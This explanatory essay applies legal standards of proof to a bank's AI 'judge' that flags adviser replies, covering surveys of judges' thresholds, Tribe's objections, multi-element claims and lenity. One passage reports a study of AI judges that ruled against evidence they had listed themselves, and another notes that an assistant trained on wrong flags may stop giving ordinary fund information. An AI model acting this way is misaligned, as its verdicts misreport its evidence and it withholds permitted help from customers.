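Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, compared judges' answers to a postal survey with those of 69 people on jury duty and 88 students. The jurors and students had listened to a recorded homicide trial. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein of the Eastern District of New York published the answers of ten judges in the district. McCauliff surveyed 195 federal judges in 1981. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) surveyed 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, at training conferences. The table gives ranges for *Fatico* and averages for the other surveys.

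| Respondents | More likely than not | Clear and convincing | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, Simon and Mahan | 61% | not asked | 89% |
| Jurors, Simon and Mahan | 77% | not asked | 79% |
| Students, Simon and Mahan | 76% | not asked | 89% |
| Judges, *Fatico* | just over 50% | 60–75% | 76–95% |
| Federal judges, McCauliff | about 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Judges, *Legal Standards By The Numbers* | 54% | 73% | 90% |

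Judges' average figure for reasonable doubt has hardly changed in four decades, but individual judges disagree widely. Of the 347 judges who gave Simon and Mahan a figure, 106 said they would need a probability of ten out of ten to convict, while 108 would have convicted at eight out of ten or less. Small differences near the top of the scale imply very different values. By Kaplan's formula, the *Fatico* judge who chose 76% treats a wrongful conviction as about three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the one who chose 95% treats it as nineteen times as bad. Jurors' average figures for the civil and criminal standards were nearly the same.

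*Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 2004 case in which the District of Columbia Court of Appeals relied on Simon and Mahan's survey. A robbery victim had rated her certainty about an identification as "seven or eight" out of ten, and the prosecution had no other evidence. The court overturned the finding of guilt, reasoning that very few judges, if any, would accept 80% as proof beyond reasonable doubt. However, almost a third of the judges in the survey would have accepted it. The court also treated the victim's stated confidence as a probability of guilt, without evidence of how often witnesses who say "seven or eight" are right. The bank would make the same mistake if it compared a model judge's raw written confidence with a legal cut-off.

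People may not apply the cut-offs they state. When Simon and Mahan asked some jurors for a probability before a verdict, those who voted guilty had given an average probability of 68%, below the 79% that jurors on average said they required. Of the jurors who gave a probability first, 38% voted guilty, compared with 51% of those who gave a verdict first, but the groups had only 32 and 37 people, so the difference could be chance. Connolly (1987) reports in *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals* that people's stated cut-offs also differ from those implied by the values they assign to right and wrong verdicts. The bank could ask its compliance staff both for a cut-off and for how bad each kind of error would be, then resolve any conflict between the two answers before choosing a threshold.

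Numbers may work better than legal phrases as instructions. In mock trials described in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, changing the legal definition of the standard had no effect on verdicts, while raising a stated figure from 51% to 71% or 91% led to more acquittals. In a small survey quoted in *Vargas v. Keane* (1996), a US appeal case, the average probability people required ranged from 79.4% to 93.9%, depending on how the instruction described reasonable doubt. Rather than rely on either kind of instruction, the bank would do better to correct the judge model's probability using labelled replies and apply the cut-off itself.

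### Tribe's case against numbers at trial

Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, argued that numbers can have more influence on a jury than they deserve. One of his examples is a California robbery trial in which the prosecutor multiplied made-up probabilities for six features of the accused couple, such as a blond ponytail and a partly yellow car, and concluded that there was one chance in twelve million that the couple was innocent. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction. Some of the features overlapped, so multiplying their probabilities was wrong. And even if one couple in twelve million had all six features, a population of 24 million couples would contain about two such couples, each with only about an even chance of being the guilty one. A bank makes this second error if it takes a 1% false alarm rate to mean that 99% of flags are correct.

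Tribe's deeper objection would apply even if the numbers were right. A jury that convicts at 95% tells the defendant that it accepts a one in twenty risk of punishing an innocent person. Tribe acknowledged that some wrongful convictions are unavoidable, but he saw a moral difference between making mistakes while trying to be certain and deliberately convicting despite a measured doubt. He also worried that jurors who had to state a probability of guilt early in a trial could no longer presume the defendant innocent while waiting to hear the defence.

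But leaving the number unstated doesn't remove the risk, and the surveys suggest that it lets one judge accept a risk of 24% while another accepts 5%. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* cites Saunders's argument that the law should quantify reasonable doubt so that defendants are treated equally.

Tribe limited his argument about accepting a measured doubt to criminal cases. It has little force against a bank that blocks a chatbot's reply, because blocking a reply doesn't condemn anyone. It matters more if the bank uses the same model judge to discipline human advisers. An adviser could reasonably object to being fired despite a doubt that the bank had measured and could have reduced by looking at more evidence.

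### The blue bus and the gatecrasher

Some cases suggest that a high probability isn't always enough to prove a claim. In an example Tribe discusses, a blue bus negligently runs someone down, and the only evidence about its owner is that the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town. The probability that the defendant is responsible is 0.8, well above the civil cut-off, yet many people think the claim should fail. In the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher case, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. If the organiser sues a spectator picked at random, the probability that they didn't pay is 0.501. If that were enough, the organiser could win against all 1,000 spectators on the same evidence, including the 499 who paid.

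Tribe answers that courts should normally demand some individual evidence, unless the claimant can explain why there is none. This encourages claimants to look for witnesses or bus records instead of relying on market share. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, replies that concern about injustice favours the claimant. In 100 such accidents, a court that always held the larger company responsible would be wrong about 20 times, compared with about 80 if it never did. However, always holding the larger company responsible would make it pay for every accident and the smaller one for none, so the smaller company would have less reason to drive carefully.

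Statistical evidence and eyewitness testimony differ in how they depend on what happened. If another company's bus had caused the accident, a witness who read the name on the bus would probably have given a different answer, but the defendant would still own four-fifths of the buses.

The bank can test its judge in a similar way by taking flagged replies, removing the words that recommend a product, and checking that the violation probability falls. It can then restore those words, change details that shouldn't matter, such as spelling or the customer's tone, and check that the probability stays about the same. The guards that rated safe replies as unsafe more often after an unsafe prompt would do badly on a test like this, because their scores depended partly on the kind of conversation a reply appeared in.

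Calibration can't detect this weakness. Suppose 70% of replies to customers who ask which fund to buy break the rule, and the judge gives each reply a probability of 0.7 without reading it. Those scores are perfectly calibrated and useful for deciding which replies to check. Given the bank's costs, they would even justify blocking the replies. But they provide no evidence against a particular adviser, whose reply may be among the 30% that were proper. Before it disciplines anyone, the bank should have an officer identify the words in the reply that broke the rule.

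### Two elements at 0.6

A claimant usually has to prove several elements, such as that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. If these two are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, each is more likely than not, but the probability that both are true is 0.36. The claimant would therefore win if the court checked the elements one at a time, but lose if it looked at the whole claim.

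US criminal law avoids the puzzle because, as Pi and colleagues note, both the overall case and every element must meet the standard. The overall requirement is harder to meet, since the elements together can't be more probable than the least probable one. With a cut-off of 10/11 and four independent, equally probable elements, each element would need a probability of about 0.977.

Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, rejects the fixed civil cut-off of 0.5 and instead compares the probabilities of competing accounts. In one example, a claimant must prove two elements. The probability that both are true is 0.36, compared with 0.24 for only the first, 0.24 for only the second and 0.16 for neither. The claimant wins because 0.36 is higher than the probability of any single alternative. The verdict would still be wrong in 64% of such cases, though the comparison may describe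 how courts choose between accounts.

It doesn't matter to the bank how a reply complied with the rule, so the bank should compare the probability of the whole violation with its cut-off. If that probability is 0.36, the reply belongs in the review band, even though each condition on its own is more likely than not to be met.

### Standards that change behaviour

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that courts should decide how strong the evidence must be by considering how the standard affects people's behaviour, rather than by fixing a probability of guilt. If courts accept weaker evidence, they deter more harmful acts, but they also punish more people who did nothing harmful, which discourages useful conduct. The best standard balances these two effects. It should be stricter when the harmful acts do less damage or are harder to deter, and when more useful conduct is at risk.

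These reactions can make a stricter standard produce more mistakes. Suppose the bank's human advisers write 200 harmless replies about funds a month, and the judge wrongly flags a tenth of them, or 20. The bank then requires stronger evidence, and the judge wrongly flags only a twentieth. The advisers now feel free to write 1,000 such replies a month, so false alarms rise to 50. Customers may still be better off, since they get many more useful replies.

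Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct, such as whether to approve a drug, differently. The decision-maker weighs the harms and benefits of each outcome by their probability. Blocking a reply before the customer sees it is mostly this kind of decision, so the cost-based cut-off fits well. Disciplining an adviser for a reply already sent is closer to a court case, because it will affect what other advisers write. Training the assistant on the judge's scores raises the same concern. If the judge often wrongly flags general information about funds, the assistant may learn to stop providing it.

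Kaplow acknowledges that the necessary facts are hard to get. The bank would have to know how many useful replies its advisers avoid writing, which it can't learn from its moderation records. It could get a rough idea by comparing what advisers write before and after it changes the cut-off.

### Stronger proof for heavier consequences

The defendant in *Fatico* had admitted a crime, and the court had to decide whether he also belonged to organised crime. That finding would probably add about five years to his time in prison. Judge Weinstein required "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, which he put at about 80%. He suggested that the ordinary civil standard might be enough for facts that would only slightly affect a sentence.

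The bank can also require stronger proof for harsher actions, but higher stakes alone don't justify a higher cut-off. Kaplow points out that higher stakes can also make wrongful acquittals worse, so the bank has to estimate how the ratio between the harms of wrongful punishment and wrongful acquittal changes with each action. The ratios for the adviser below are only illustrative, and the cut-offs assume that no further review is available.

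| Action | Harm of acting wrongly, compared with wrongly not acting | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Block a reply | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| Give an adviser a formal warning | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Dismiss an adviser | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |

When violations are rare, a flag alone falls far short of the last two cut-offs. The judge that flags 95% of violations and 1% of compliant replies is 95 times as likely to flag a violation as a compliant reply. If one reply in 1,000 is a violation, that ratio must exceed 999 for a flagged reply to be more likely than not a violation, and it must reach 9,990 for the probability to be 0.91.

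*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes a similar comparison for tools that label people as high risk for violence. It finds that such labels often imply far less confidence than readers may assume. The paper uses standards of proof only as benchmarks, because US law hasn't settled what probability of future crime justifies detaining someone before trial. Few recent papers seem to apply proof standards to automated verdicts, and it is hard to find one that tests whether a compliance judge applies a stated standard consistently.

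### When a fact stays unknown

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that a court still decides a case when the evidence is insufficient, and that the burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact remains unproven. The paper argues that an AI system must be able to recognise when a fact is unproven, and that deciding on insufficient evidence instead would undermine procedural justice.

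Suppose the bank's rule has an exception for customers who asked only for an example, and the earlier messages are missing. The bank can first ask an officer to look for them, an option a court usually lacks at the end of a trial. If nobody can find them, the bank needs a default. It could require whoever relies on the exception to prove it, in which case the reply counts as a violation, or it could require the compliance department to prove that the exception doesn't apply. The first default makes sense when the bank is deciding whether to block a reply, because missed violations do a lot of harm, and the second when it is deciding whether to discipline an adviser.

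The bank should record such outcomes as "unproven". If it labels them "compliant" or "violation" and uses them to calibrate the judge, the judge's probabilities will partly reflect the default rule instead of what customers asked.

Letting a judge return "unproven" may not be enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that ruled for one side although their instructions allowed an undecided verdict. When the researchers had the judges list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling, most still ruled against evidence they had listed. Two open-weight models did so less often, one in 27 of 58 cases and the other in 13 of 37. The bank could have a separate program check the judge's list and send a reply to an officer whenever the list contains substantial evidence on both sides.

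### When the rule stays unclear

A standard of proof applies to doubt about facts. Courts handle doubt about what a law means separately, by interpreting its text and purpose. If a criminal statute is still seriously ambiguous after that, US courts may apply the rule of lenity and choose the reading that favours the defendant. One reason for this rule is that people should have fair warning of what the law forbids.

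A single violation probability doesn't show whether the doubt is about the facts or about what the rule means. Suppose the bank is 95% sure that an adviser sent the index fund sentence without the customer asking for an example, and 60% sure that the rule covers such a sentence. The violation probability is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. In another case, a customer received the message "put your savings in fund X today", but damaged records leave only a 0.57 probability that this adviser sent it. Better records could settle the second case, but more evidence about the conversation can't settle whether the rule covers the sentence in the first.

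If the bank disciplined advisers whenever a violation was more likely than not, it would treat the two cases alike. Under a rule like lenity, it would clear the first adviser however strong the evidence about the message, and decide the second case by its standard of proof. Lenity is less suitable for deciding whether to block a reply, because nobody faces punishment and the rule exists to protect customers. The bank could block the index fund sentence while its meaning is in dispute, publish a ruling, and discipline advisers only for similar sentences they send after the ruling.
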